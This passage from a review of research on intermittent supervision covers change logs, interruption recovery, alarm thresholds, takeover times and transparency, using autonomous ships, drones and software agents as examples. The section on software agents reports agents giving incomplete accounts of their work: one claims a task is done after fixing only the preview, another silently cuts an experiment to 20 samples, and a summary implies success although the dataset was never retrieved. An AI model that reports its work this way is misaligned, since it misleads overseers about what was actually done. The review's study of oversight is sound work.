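| Change log | Listed the time, aircraft and type of each change in a table linked to the map | 100% reported, with the fewest errors |

Participants with the change log responded 57 per cent faster than those with only the map, and they missed nothing. But they still took about ten seconds to report a change that had happened while the screen was blank, compared with one second for a change they could see happening. St. John and colleagues think the delay was mostly because several changes were waiting at once.

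The plain replay did worse than no aid. Participants using it took 32 seconds to report a change that happened during a gap, compared with 23 seconds with the map alone, and they reported only half of these changes. The displays differed more for changes other than ring crossings, which were harder to see.

Replay fails because it shows the events in their original order but leaves the viewer to pick out the aircraft that matters among 50 moving ones. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute gap takes six seconds to watch, so its five or six changes go by at about one a second. The students who watched dials for Eisma and colleagues missed half the crossings at roughly that pace. Viewers can tell that an aircraft has just crossed a ring because it is still close to the ring when the replay ends. A change of speed leaves no such trace, and the map did not show altitude at all.

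Participants kept using the plain replay throughout, playing it 31, 34 and 31 times in the three scenarios, although each scenario had only five gaps. St. John and colleagues attribute this to naive realism, a misplaced faith in realistic displays. The explanation is plausible, because someone who sees two changes in a replay cannot know that there were five. But each participant had only one aid, so they were not choosing the replay over the log.

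The lasting markers failed in another way. Participants could tell which aircraft had changed, but often had to guess how. Likewise, a returning supervisor who saw a red triangle on Ship B would know that something had happened, but not that the ship had stopped for a fishing boat.

The experiment probably overstates how useful the log would be to a supervisor. Participants had to report significant changes, and the log listed exactly those changes, so they could copy out each entry without considering what it meant. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can use a perfect list, but a supervisor needs to do more than that. The earlier experiment with undergraduates was somewhat more demanding, since participants had to identify the most threatening changes. On a crowded map, they identified changes 80 per cent faster with the log than with no aid, and 40 per cent faster than with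 a separate table and circles around the changed aircraft. Much of the second gain came from linking the table to the map. When participants selected an entry, the map highlighted the aircraft, so they did not have to search for it.

### Markers that restore accuracy but not speed

Van der Kleij and colleagues tested a simpler aid in a setting closer to the shore centre. Twenty-two students supervised a simulated vessel that used its own thrusters to hold its position at sea. They followed nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to "Detach". Written rules, available throughout, linked each response to the number of readings that had crossed a limit or behaved abnormally.

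In half of the scenarios, participants spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Separately, in half of the scenarios, the software put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen sharply, and left it there. Every participant experienced all four combinations.

| Before the alarm | Arrows | Correct responses | Time to a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the readings | No | 80% | 14.6 seconds |
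| Watched the readings | Yes | 70% | 14.8 seconds |
| Did another task | No | 58% | 26.4 seconds |
| Did another task | Yes | 78% | 23.9 seconds |

With the arrows, people were almost as accurate after an interruption as those who had watched throughout without help, and they reported better awareness and less effort. Each person faced only three scenarios of each kind, so the gain amounts to about 0.6 more correct responses out of three.

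The arrows improved speed much less. The interruption slowed people by nearly 12 seconds, and the arrows reduced that delay by only 2.5 seconds, a gain that would not have been statistically significant in a two-sided test. Van der Kleij and colleagues use the four stages to explain the remaining delay. They argue that the arrows helped people detect changes but not reorient, which means recalling what they had been doing. Another, simpler explanation is that people who had been watching could apply the rules as the readings changed and have an answer almost ready when the alarm sounded, whereas those who came back had to start from nothing. Either way, 24 seconds would exceed the shorter of the two time limits that Veitch, Alsos and Cheng set for their vessel supervisors.

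The arrows did not help people who watched throughout. Their accuracy was ten points lower with the arrows, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Some complained afterwards that the arrows were annoying and gave them more to attend to. The paper concludes that the arrows increased these people's workload, but the workload ratings barely differed (52.7 against 49.6 on a scale of 150), and the paper reports no test of that difference.

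An aid for catching up should therefore appear when someone has been away and disappear once they have caught up. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest using eye movements to detect when someone needs the aid, since people trying to recover their awareness scan more objects and look at each one more briefly. In a shore centre, the software could instead record when the supervisor last opened a ship's panel and mark only what has changed since.

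### When a list gets in the way

Lists of changes do not always help. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015), Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues had 62 students defend a simulated frigate by classifying aircraft by threat, judging how soon hostile ones would arrive, and firing missiles at them. One group had only the radar screen and its controls. Another also had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and the third had a table of changes modelled on the log from the earlier experiments. In half of the four-minute scenarios, three questions about the mission replaced the screen for 24 seconds.

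Both aids delayed students' first action after an interruption, which took 2.1 seconds with no aid, 2.6 with the table and 3.0 with the timeline. Students with the timeline also defended the ship less well. The table seemed to have the same effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students with the table rated their mental load higher, although they spent only 5 per cent of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at it.

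Part of the reason is that the table listed every change, relevant or not, so there was little reason to expect anything useful in it. The table also had no chance to be useful in the experiment, because no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it. Hodgetts and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of losing concentration from the effect of missing an event. Their result is therefore good evidence that a cluttered table is a burden, but we can infer little from it about a supervisor who has missed something.

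Defence was also weaker in uninterrupted scenarios, so the aid did harm by being on the screen all the time. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing such aids just after an interruption, when people are busiest, and bringing them back gradually. Van der Kleij and colleagues' results instead support showing the aid only after an interruption. The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Students on the frigate had to deal with aircraft as soon as they returned and had nothing to catch up on. The supervisor at 2:40 is more likely to have missed something and to have half a minute to read about it.

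The students' eye movements also raise doubts about how far memory for goals applies to a changing scene. On that theory, people resume a task using cues from before the interruption, so those who look back at the same place should recover fastest. Students with the timeline returned to the same area of the screen 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for students with no aid, yet those with no aid recovered faster. Hodgetts and colleagues think people build a new picture of the situation instead of retrieving the old one. That makes sense for Ship B, because the boats around it at 2:00 have moved by 2:40. A supervisor's own intentions, such as waiting to approve a route, do not change when the boats move, so a written reminder of them could still help.

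Studies of drone supervision have found mixed results for timelines. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Scott, Mercier and colleagues tested nine students who supervised four drones. Six times in 35 minutes, the students went to another room for about two minutes to look up addresses on an online map. This is one of the few experiments in which people physically left. Some students had no aid. Others had a timeline with a bookmark for each event, and could click a bookmark to see the drone map as it was at that moment. A third group also had a replay at about ten times normal speed.

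The history mattered most when a decision depended on a trend. In one case, a threat had appeared on a drone's route, and several detours would avoid it. The northern detour was better because the threat had been moving south while the student was away, but the current map alone did not show that movement. For such decisions, students tended to recover fastest with the bookmarks, probably because they could jump between events without watching what happened in between.

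The study had so few participants that almost none of its results are certain. Students with either aid reported 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent without an aid, but recovery times did not differ reliably. The paper describes their simple decisions as significantly more accurate with an aid, although its test gives p = 0.102, which misses even the lenient threshold of 0.1. The most useful finding, from watching the students work, is that they relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets and found the ones about drone status distracting. Scott and colleagues advise designers to include only events that bear on the mission's goals.

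Two later studies gave a timeline to a commander in charge of a team of drone operators. In both, the timeline improved decisions, but the results differ on speed. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (2007), Wan, Scott and Cummings found that the timeline made recovery slower but decisions better, especially in complex situations, and that it helped people with military experience less than it helped others. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (2014), Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings found that an interactive timeline made recovery both faster and more accurate. Whether a timeline saves time may depend on how much has happened, because checking it takes time even when it is empty. For Ship A on an empty sea, one line saying that nothing significant has changed since 2:00 would save most of that time.

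### Returning to a software agent

People who use software agents are often away for much longer. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes someone who asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF, and goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. The user has to remember that the request covered both, notice that the export is still broken, and write the next instruction.

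Omo gives each project a permanent room, either in the game Minecraft or in a programming environment, with the agent's live terminal inside. The familiar place is meant to remind the person what they planned to do there. Its developers have no evidence yet that this works, except from their own use. They also cite research in which walking through a doorway caused forgetting, and an experiment in which going back to the original room did not restore the memory.

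Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan to compare these rooms with a list of well-named sessions and with a fixed two-dimensional layout. Participants would leave several small projects and come back after a short break and again the next day. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give a suitable next instruction. This is a better test than reaction time, since someone can resume quickly and do the wrong thing. Other researchers' completed user studies fall short of this test in different ways.

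AgentGUI is an interface that displays an agent's history as a feed of separate events, a timeline of how it spent its time and a set of output files. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about finished runs, such as which files the agent had produced and how long each activity took. Participants needed 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with an existing dashboard. They answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, although one very low score accounts for part of that gap. But they had not started these runs or left them, so they had no goal of their own to recall, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. The study therefore tested how well people find facts in a history, whereas a returning user must first work out which facts to look for.

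*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a real return after time away. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for about 84 minutes. A typical run produced 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each researcher then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in the Atlas interface and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. Atlas draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show what the agent pursued, what it postponed, and what it ruled out and why.

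The researchers rated Atlas much higher than the chat window for understanding the agent's decisions, with a median of 6.0 out of 7 against 3.8, and rated their workload lower. The chat window contained the same record of rejected and postponed directions, but people had to find them in a long narrative. A complete record is therefore not enough for catching up. However, Suh and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the decisions. They did not check whether people using Atlas found more of the agent's mistakes, and a tidy tree could make people feel well informed when they are not.

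*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from everyday work. Its tool shows developers which of their stored instructions a coding agent is using and checks after each turn whether the agent followed them. Nine developers used it for a week. One gave the agent a task, left to write a paper, and returned to find that the tool had flagged an instruction the agent had not followed. In the past, the developer said, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation." Another used the running record of each session to catch up on progress instead of keeping notes by hand.

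These reports show that such a record can be useful after a real absence, but nobody measured how often it helped or what it missed. Six of the nine developers let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week. Zhang and colleagues link this to a greater willingness to delegate, which would be a good sign only if the developers were still catching errors. They also ran a controlled study in which 132 people did better work with MemoSync than with two other ways of managing an agent's memory, but it did not test returning after time away.

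### Deciding what counts as significant

Every change log needs a rule for what to include. A supervisor checking Ship B for half a minute can read perhaps ten short entries, but the ship's systems may have recorded thousands of changes since 2:00.

Smallman and St. John suggest setting the rule by studying the task and interviewing the people who do it. One of their examples is a user who cares about an aircraft's altitude only when it drops below 10,000 feet. A more advanced rule could respond to changes in how threatening an aircraft is. An equivalent rule for Ship B would log a change of speed only if it altered the predicted arrival time or the clearance from another vessel. The log could then include the same two-knot reduction when the ship is among fishing boats but omit it in open water.

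A useful log also needs to compare each reading with two earlier values, one from a few seconds before and one from the supervisor's last visit, because each comparison misses changes that the other catches. The arrows in the positioning experiment responded to changes over the past five seconds. An engine temperature that climbs by half a degree a minute rises 20 degrees in forty minutes but only about 0.04 degrees in any five seconds, so a rule of that kind would never mark it. Comparing the current temperature with its value at the last visit would catch the rise. But that comparison alone would miss Ship B's emergency stop, because by 2:40 the ship looked much as it had at 2:00.

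Some important events involve no change. A sensor can freeze and go on showing a normal value. In the positioning experiment, a frozen reading could be a sign of failure, but the arrows marked only rises and falls. A ship can also fail to make a planned turn, which looks like steady progress on the screen. To catch this, the log has to compare what happened with the plan. MemoSync's check similarly looks for departures from instructions the developer has already given.

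Filtering events one at a time can hide a pattern. A rule that dropped brief alarms would have removed all 18 of the *Viking Sky*'s oil warnings, while a rule that kept them would have filled a short log with near-identical lines. A single entry giving the number of alarms, the generators involved and the time since the first alarm would have taken little space and looked much more worrying.

None of the change-log experiments tested what happens when the log leaves out something important. Suppose a log lists every important change of the kinds its designers foresaw, but misses the 10 per cent that are of other kinds. A supervisor who reads only the log learns of 90 per cent of the important changes. One who searches the map without a log might find 60 per cent, as participants did in 2005. Reading the log alone reveals more on average as long as unforeseen kinds make up less than 40 per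 cent of important changes. A supervisor who reads the log and then searches the map, finding 60 per cent of what the log left out, learns of 96 per cent.

That last figure is optimistic because the changes a designer did not foresee may also be hard for a supervisor to spot, just as Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands that its classifier had let through. A supervisor with a good log also has less reason to search the map, particularly after months of complete logs. The average also doesn't reflect that an unforeseen change may do far more harm than the familiar ones.

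Even an accurate error log or summary from a software agent can omit what a returning supervisor needs to know. One researcher interviewed for the Atlas study found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. An error log would have been empty because nothing had failed. Later, when six people used Atlas in their own work, one concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the full history showed that the agent had never retrieved the dataset. Summaries that agents write themselves may also be inaccurate.

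Each entry in a log should link to the underlying record, and the log should state what it covers. If the connection to Ship C was down from 2:10 to 2:25 and the ship has not yet sent its stored data, an empty stretch in the log means only that no reports arrived. The log should show that gap as its own entry so that the supervisor does not assume nothing happened during those fifteen minutes.

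## Calling the supervisor back

A change log helps only once the supervisor opens it. If a fishing boat fails to give way to Ship B at 2:25, the next check at 2:40 may come too late. An alert gets the supervisor's attention sooner, but it also interrupts voyage planning or a telephone call, often for something the ship would have handled well by itself.

### When an alert is worth the interruption

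Suppose something happens on a ship, and its software can either alert the supervisor now or leave a note for the next planned check. On average, an immediate alert does more good than harm if

*p* · *q* · *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the ship will handle the event badly on its own, and *H* is the harm if it does. *q* is how much an immediate alert, compared with a note, raises the supervisor's chance of preventing that harm. *c* is the loss caused by the interruption. The examples below use invented numbers and measure *H* and *c* in minutes of the supervisor's working time. An interruption takes five minutes, two to deal with the alert and three to get back into the voyage plan.

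At 3:00, Ship A recommends one of two ports and needs an answer by 5:00. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has picked the wrong one, which would waste 300 minutes. But the supervisor will check the ship several times before 5:00, so an immediate alert improves the chance of catching the mistake by only one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.01 × 300, or 0.6 minutes, so the question can wait on the ship's panel. By 4:45, the supervisor may not check again in time. If an alert at that point improves the chance by 50 percentage points, the expected gain is 30 minutes, and the ship should call the supervisor.

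Ship B has planned a turn to avoid the fishing boat. The turn has a 1 per cent chance of causing a collision, perhaps because the radar has missed a second boat. Suppose a collision does as much harm as losing a year of the supervisor's work, about 100,000 minutes, and an immediate alert raises the chance of preventing it by 50 percentage points. The expected gain from the alert is 500 minutes, a hundred times the time lost to the interruption.

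An event can also be too urgent for an alert to help. With ten seconds left, hardly anyone could understand the situation in time, so *q* is close to zero. The ship should act first and report afterwards.

Designers can use the same comparison to choose the strength of the signal. A chime gets a faster response than a light at the edge of the screen but disturbs the supervisor more, so a stronger signal raises both *q* and *c*. The best signal has the largest value of *pqH* − *c*. For Ship A at 3:00 that is a line on the panel, and for Ship B it is a chime.

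### False alarms and missed alarms

With these numbers, Ship B should raise an alert whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 10,000. A supervisor who received thousands of needless alerts would soon stop responding promptly, and *q* would fall. The rule therefore has to account for how each alert affects the supervisor's response to later ones.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (not checking when there is no warning). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while failures to warn reduce reliance if the supervisor finds out about them.

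In another invented example, each of the three ships has one problem in ten hours, and the software assesses each ship once a minute. That makes 1,800 assessments and three real problems. The company can choose between a sensitive alarm and a stricter one:

| | Sensitive alarm | Stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ten hours | 18 (1% of assessments) | 1.8 (0.1%) |
| Real problems it detects | 2.7 of 3 | 2.1 of 3 |
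| Share of alarms that are real | 13% | 54% |
| Share of alarms the supervisor acts on in time | 50% | 95% |
| Real problems the supervisor deals with | 1.35 | 2.0 |

The stricter alarm detects fewer problems, but the supervisor deals with more problems overall. This result depends on the assumed compliance rate, and the sensitive alarm would do better if the supervisor acted in time on more than about 74 per cent of its warnings. A shore centre can find out which alarm would work better only by recording how its supervisors respond.

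On the *Viking Sky*, the morning's 18 oil alarms had all cleared within seconds, which gave the crew little reason to treat the next one differently. But the alarms that began at 13:37 indicated a real danger. According to Porathe, a generator shut down eight minutes later, and the ship lost all power at 13:58, after 21 minutes of warning.

The shore supervisor has to rely on the alarm, because nobody can prepare a voyage plan while constantly looking for problems it has missed. But even justified reliance carries a risk. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues point out in *Automation Transparency* that people who work with highly reliable automation give more attention to other tasks, so they are less likely to be looking when it fails.

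Supervisors also learn about false alarms faster than missed problems, because every false alarm interrupts them, while a missed problem may leave no trace on the screen. They could end up distrusting the alarm when it sounds but still assuming that silence means nothing is wrong. To correct this, a shore centre could search its records after each shift for problems the alarm should have caught, and show them to the supervisor.

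### Reports the agent sends and reports the supervisor requests

An agent can send reports and questions unprompted, or it can wait for the supervisor to ask. Unprompted messages can distract people without their realizing it. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019), 40 people watched a street while a simulated robot searched a building. In each six-minute scenario, participants had to identify 28 events, such as the arrival of a dangerous vehicle. In half of the scenarios, the robot only displayed information. In the others, it also occasionally asked participants to confirm the reasoning behind their actions.

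The robot's questions lowered the average number of correct identifications from 26.9 to 26.5 and raised the number of missed events from 0.84 to 1.15. Correct identifications fell only when the display showed just the robot's own reasoning, not when it also showed the robot's estimate of the participant's reasoning. Situation awareness, workload and trust did not change, but participants found the robot more likeable and more intelligent when it asked questions. The losses were small, but a company that chose an interface based on its supervisors' preferences could pick the one that made them miss more events.

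When an agent needs help, its request should show where each option leads. *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 29 US soldiers looked for threats in a simulated city while a robot asked them which route to take or which building to watch, making 32 requests in about ten minutes. Soldiers chose the right route 72 per cent of the time with long arrows that traced each route past its obstacles, compared with 55 per cent with short arrows. However, they rated the long arrows as more mentally demanding, at 21 out of 100 against 13. They chose the right building 57 per cent of the time when the display put plain boxes around the candidates and 45 per cent when it also greyed out the surroundings, though they rated the greyed-out version slightly easier to use. The simulation paused during each request, so the experiment could not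 measure how much the requests disrupted the search for threats.

In other scenarios, the same soldiers could request reports from the robot whenever they liked, and the search for threats continued while they read. They asked every 12.4 seconds on average, almost as often as the robot had new information, which was every ten seconds. The task encouraged frequent requests, because soldiers had to judge from successive reports whether the robot's route was safe. They requested 9.2 reports per route when people appeared in the street at the fastest rate, compared with 12.9 at the moderate rate. Barber and colleagues conclude that a robot should adapt its reports to how busy the person is instead of sending them at fixed intervals. For a shore centre, this is also a reason not to rely on supervisors to request urgent news, because a busy supervisor will ask less often whatever is happening at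 sea.

MIRIAM, a chat program for people who supervise underwater vehicles, combines the two approaches. Users can ask about a vehicle's plan, progress, faults and past activities, or tell the program to remind them of something later (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017). The program also sends unprompted warnings, for example about a low battery or a change of objective, and pins critical alerts to the screen. Pinning matters to someone who has been away, because later messages would otherwise push the alert out of view. Answering on request also suits explanations that most people will rarely need. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) give the example of a user who asks a vehicle "Why are you spiralling up?" and learns that it is going to get a GPS fix.

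In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) tested MIRIAM with 16 people who had helped develop the vehicles' existing map display. They watched a recording of a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the map and the chat available. The researchers paused it to ask eight questions, and participants answered 85 per cent correctly. They used the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers on average and the map for 3.9, sometimes consulting both. Those who used the chat more answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for how strongly each person preferred to think spatially.

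Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that the chat supports situation awareness, but the evidence is weak because every participant had the chat and none used the map alone. Participants could also type some of the researchers' questions straight into the chat. A returning supervisor has no one to supply those questions, and would not think to ask Ship B about an emergency stop they don't know about.

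Five participants praised the notifications, and two thought there was sometimes too much information, though this may have been partly because the mission was speeded up. The program gave a suitable answer to about 79 per cent of what people typed. A misunderstood instruction would be more serious than a misunderstood question. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, an agent interpreted people's reports and asked them to approve its interpretations. Its interpretations were right 92 per cent of the time, and people sometimes approved the wrong ones. If a supervisor types an instruction to keep Ship B north of a shoal, the display should draw the resulting route on the chart, where a mistake is easier to see than in a sentence.

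### Signals before the alarm

Supervisors might respond better to an alarm if they had some warning that one was becoming likely. A peripheral display, such as a light that changes colour or a seat that vibrates, can give this warning without requiring a direct look. It interrupts very little, so it can start when the risk is still too low to justify a chime.

Kunze and colleagues tested a related idea with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway in varying fog while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel also displayed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat. The heartbeat ran at 50 beats a minute in clear air and 140 in thick fog, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The automation failed once, and prompted the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

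Drivers with the heartbeat display adjusted their trust and their gaze to the conditions, knew more about the situation before the failure, and took over more safely. They also reported a heavier workload, and the display hindered their work on the tablet. Both problems probably arose because drivers had to look at the instrument panel to read the display. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, later compared the heartbeat display with a peripheral one. The peripheral display reduced monitoring glances and effort, and kept the benefits for driving and trust.

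In an earlier driving study by Helldin and colleagues, which Kunze and colleagues summarise, some drivers saw the automation's uncertainty as a row of seven bars. These drivers spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than the other drivers, yet they took over faster when necessary. The result is encouraging for intermittent supervision. Knowing when the automation is confident may help people choose safer moments to look away.

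The shore supervisor might gain more from such a signal than the drivers did, because drivers could see the fog for themselves, while someone ashore may not know that visibility around Ship B has dropped. But the signal can cover only uncertainty that the ship can measure. If the radar misses a boat without any sign of trouble, the light will stay green. The supervisor will also soon stop noticing a light that is amber for a whole coastal passage, so it should mark each rise in uncertainty as well as the current level. A supervisor who has left the room won't see the light and needs a call on a telephone or pager.

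### What appears when the alarm sounds

Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, proposes a screen for a supervisor who arrives at the desk without knowing what is wrong. In the example, another vessel is approaching from the port side. It should give way but shows no sign of doing so. The collision rules tell the autonomous ship to hold its course at first, but allow it to act alone once the other vessel is clearly not going to. The parts of the screen appear together. Porathe explains them in roughly the order in which a supervisor would need them:

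| Part of the screen | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured border | Orange, for a warning | Shows the urgency at once; yellow means information and red means alarm |
| Icon at the top left | The other ship's type and size, and the side it would show to someone on the bridge | Identifies the problem without reading |
| Countdown | 36 seconds, as a number and a graphic | Shows when the ship will act on its own |
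| Symbol for conditions | Visibility, wind and current | Shows, among other things, whether the special rules for poor visibility apply |
| Text | The problem, the rule that applies and the planned manoeuvre | Reveals the ship's interpretation, so that the supervisor can disagree with it |
| Map or camera view | The vessels' positions | Lets the supervisor recognise the situation quickly |

Each part has a fixed place, so that operators can learn where to look through practice. A button below the text carries out the planned manoeuvre immediately. Porathe's 2023 paper adds other manoeuvres the supervisor could choose with a click. It also suggests letting the supervisor click on the other vessel's intended route, if its crew has announced it by radio. The ship could then plan with information its own sensors cannot supply.

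Porathe published the screen as a first sketch of work in progress and reports no test with operators, so nobody knows how quickly people would understand it or whether this order is the best one. If the ship's software fails to detect a problem, the screen will not open, and if it misclassifies one, the icon will give the supervisor the wrong idea before they read anything else. The sketch shows the current situation and the next action but not what led up to them, so it would need a link to the change log.

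### How long it takes to take over

Thirty-six seconds is very little time for someone who has been working on something else. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports an experiment with gamers and navigators that used similar time limits. Each of the 32 participants handled two incidents, one in which the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and one in which the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

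Gamers did no better or worse than navigators. Three vessels, a 20-second limit and a lack of decision support each made performance worse, but the experiment is too small to show much about how these conditions combine. If participants were evenly distributed, only about four faced all three conditions at once, which is the case a designer would most like to know about. The researchers also chose the time limits, so the results do not show how long people need.

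When a junior officer calls for help, a ship's captain has to come to the bridge, work out what is happening and take charge, much like a supervisor answering an alarm. In a 2025 survey by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, 47 master mariners estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and be ready to decide in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes on a routine call. For their most stressful call, they recalled needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available.

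That leaves an average of five minutes to act, but averages are a poor guide to safety. Nine of the captains said they would need five minutes in an emergency. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The longest estimate was ten minutes. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

The captains gave these figures from memory. The figures include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor already at the desk does not have to make. But the captains had the advantages of being responsible for only one ship, being able to see out of the window, and having an officer to explain the problem. The supervisor of an uncrewed ship has only the alarms, which the captains found less effective than an officer's handover. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and 11 called the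 alarms ineffective.

A ship can plan for a slow response if the supervisor's maximum response time is known. Porathe proposes operator readiness levels, which set this maximum for each part of an operator's shift. Suppose Ship B has to turn in six minutes. If its supervisor is guaranteed to be ready within three minutes, at least three minutes remain to change the plan. If the guarantee is ten minutes, the ship cannot count on a decision in time, so it should slow down early to gain time or act on its own.

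### If nobody answers

In Porathe's design, the ship always acts when the countdown ends, even if no one has responded or the link is down. It must never hand control to an operator who is not ready. The fallback, the action the ship takes without an answer, is therefore part of its normal operation, and the display should show it as soon as the alert appears.

An automatic safety action can itself be dangerous, as the engine shutdown on the *Viking Sky* was. The ship's oil tanks were only 28 to 40 per cent full, and the oil sloshed as the ship rolled, which triggered the sensors. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to keep the engines running, even at the risk of wrecking them, because sheltered water was only about half an hour away. The proposed screen would include the option "Defer engine shutdown".

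A fallback that is safe in one place may be unsafe in another. Stopping is reasonable for Ship B in open water, but not where a current would carry it onto a shoal. The software should recalculate the fallback as the ship moves, and the display should show what the ship will do, when it will start, and how long the result will remain safe. For example, the display might read, "If nobody answers, Ship B will turn to starboard at 2:31 and then wait east of the shoal. It will be safe there until 3:15, when the tide turns." A supervisor who arrives late can use the 3:15 limit to see how much time is left.

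Silencing the chime should not stop the countdown, because an acknowledgement, like those on the *Viking Sky*, records only that someone noticed the alarm. The display should also show that the ship has received no instruction. If the supervisor still gives none, the software can alert a colleague while there is time. If each of them independently misses one call in ten, both will miss one in a hundred. The true figure would be higher in a storm that causes trouble on several ships, because both people are likely to be busy.

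Once the fallback has begun, the display should remove the options that no longer apply. A supervisor who arrives ten seconds into Ship B's turn and orders a turn the other way could cause the collision the ship was avoiding. The display should show that the turn is under way and whether changing it is still safe. A supervisor who takes control may not have steered a ship for years, so Porathe suggests that they set a heading and speed or move points on the planned route, and leave the steering to the ship.

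If Ship C needs help while its link is down, no alert will reach the shore. The display can show only the fallback the ship was carrying when contact ended and when that fallback would begin. It should mark each of the supervisor's commands as undelivered until the ship confirms it.

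## Explaining before and after the work

Christopher Miller's idea of displaced transparency is to do much of the explaining while planning a mission and debriefing after it, so that the supervisor has less to take in while the agent is working. Suppose Ship B sends an alert saying it will wait east of the shoal if nobody answers. A supervisor who approved that fallback before the voyage will recognise it at once, but one who has never seen it will have to study the chart.

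### Miller's argument

Miller accepts that transparency generally helps people who work with automation. But reading an explanation takes attention, which people tend to have least of while the agent is acting. Organisations often introduce automation because their staff have too much to do, so an explanation that arrives during the work competes with the supervisor's other tasks. Under radio jamming or in deep space, it may not arrive at all. Miller adds that experiments have rarely examined workload in overloaded periods, or have used only coarse ratings such as NASA-TLX.

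The next premise concerns what an explanation contains. Planners already know much of what the SAT levels call for before the agent acts, and some of the rest is still useful afterwards. For Ship B, the material might divide like this:

| SAT level | Before departure | During the voyage | After arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Destination, route, planned speeds | Position, faults, current manoeuvre | How closely the ship kept to its plan |
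| Reasoning | Priorities, rules for choosing a route | What the ship has just detected | Why it rejected the alternatives |
| Projection | Expected times, fallback for each stage | Revised times, present confidence | How accurate its predictions were |

If both premises hold, some of the explaining can move to before or after the work. The items in the middle column, which include the most urgent ones, must still be explained during it. Lyons, in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already allowed for information before, during or after an interaction. Miller adds a reason to prefer the quieter periods.

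Moving explanation from the checks to a briefing before the work saves time only if it shortens the checks enough. A supervisor who checks three ships every 20 minutes makes 72 checks in an eight-hour shift. Briefings of ten minutes per ship save time overall if they shorten the average check by more than 25 seconds. People may also examine a plan more closely than a single action, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts.

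### A three-hour reconnaissance mission

Miller illustrates the argument with a mission that a supervisor and an agent plan together. The agent spends the first hour travelling to the search area and the second hour searching. It then reaches a decision point. If it has found a target, it monitors the target for another hour, and otherwise it heads for the exit.

Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor has received no message but can still work out that the agent is on its way in and roughly where it is. They also know that it is travelling to start the search, which should begin in fifteen minutes. The plan alone has given them some information at all three SAT levels.

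Soon after the two-hour mark, the agent sends the single word "Monitoring", which would explain almost nothing to someone who had never seen the plan. The supervisor has seen it, and can infer that the agent found a target during the search, stayed for that reason, and will probably remain until the end of the third hour.

However, the inference is only as good as the agent's judgement. Suppose that one mission in five has a real target, and that the agent detects 90 per cent of real targets but also reports a target on 10 per cent of missions without one. When the agent's plan shows "Monitoring", a real target is then present only 69 per cent of the time (0.18/0.26). The supervisor can work out from the plan what the agent believes, but still needs a picture or a sensor reading to check whether the belief is correct.

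Miller also considers a fuel leak that rules out an hour of monitoring. The supervisor and the agent already know roughly where the agent is, how far it has to travel home and which objective it must give up, so a short message about the leak is enough for both to revise the plan in the same way. A supervisor who missed the report of a target might ask, "Why are you monitoring?" Because the plan allows only one reason to monitor, the agent can tell from the question that the supervisor missed the report.

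A headwind is harder to deal with. If it cuts the agent's speed by a quarter, the journey in takes 80 minutes instead of 60, and the supervisor's estimate of the agent's position at 45 minutes is wrong. If the agent still leaves at the two-hour mark, it has searched for only 40 minutes, and "Traversing", the word for heading to the exit, no longer means that it completed a search and found nothing. A planning session should settle details like whether the search ends at a fixed time or after a full hour, because without that agreement, reporting the headwind wouldn't solve the problem.

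### Explaining only the difference

Miller uses a theory called model reconciliation to explain why planning and debriefing should have this effect. People who understand a task the same way rarely need to explain their decisions to each other, and when their understandings differ, an explanation has to cover only the difference. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in that model.

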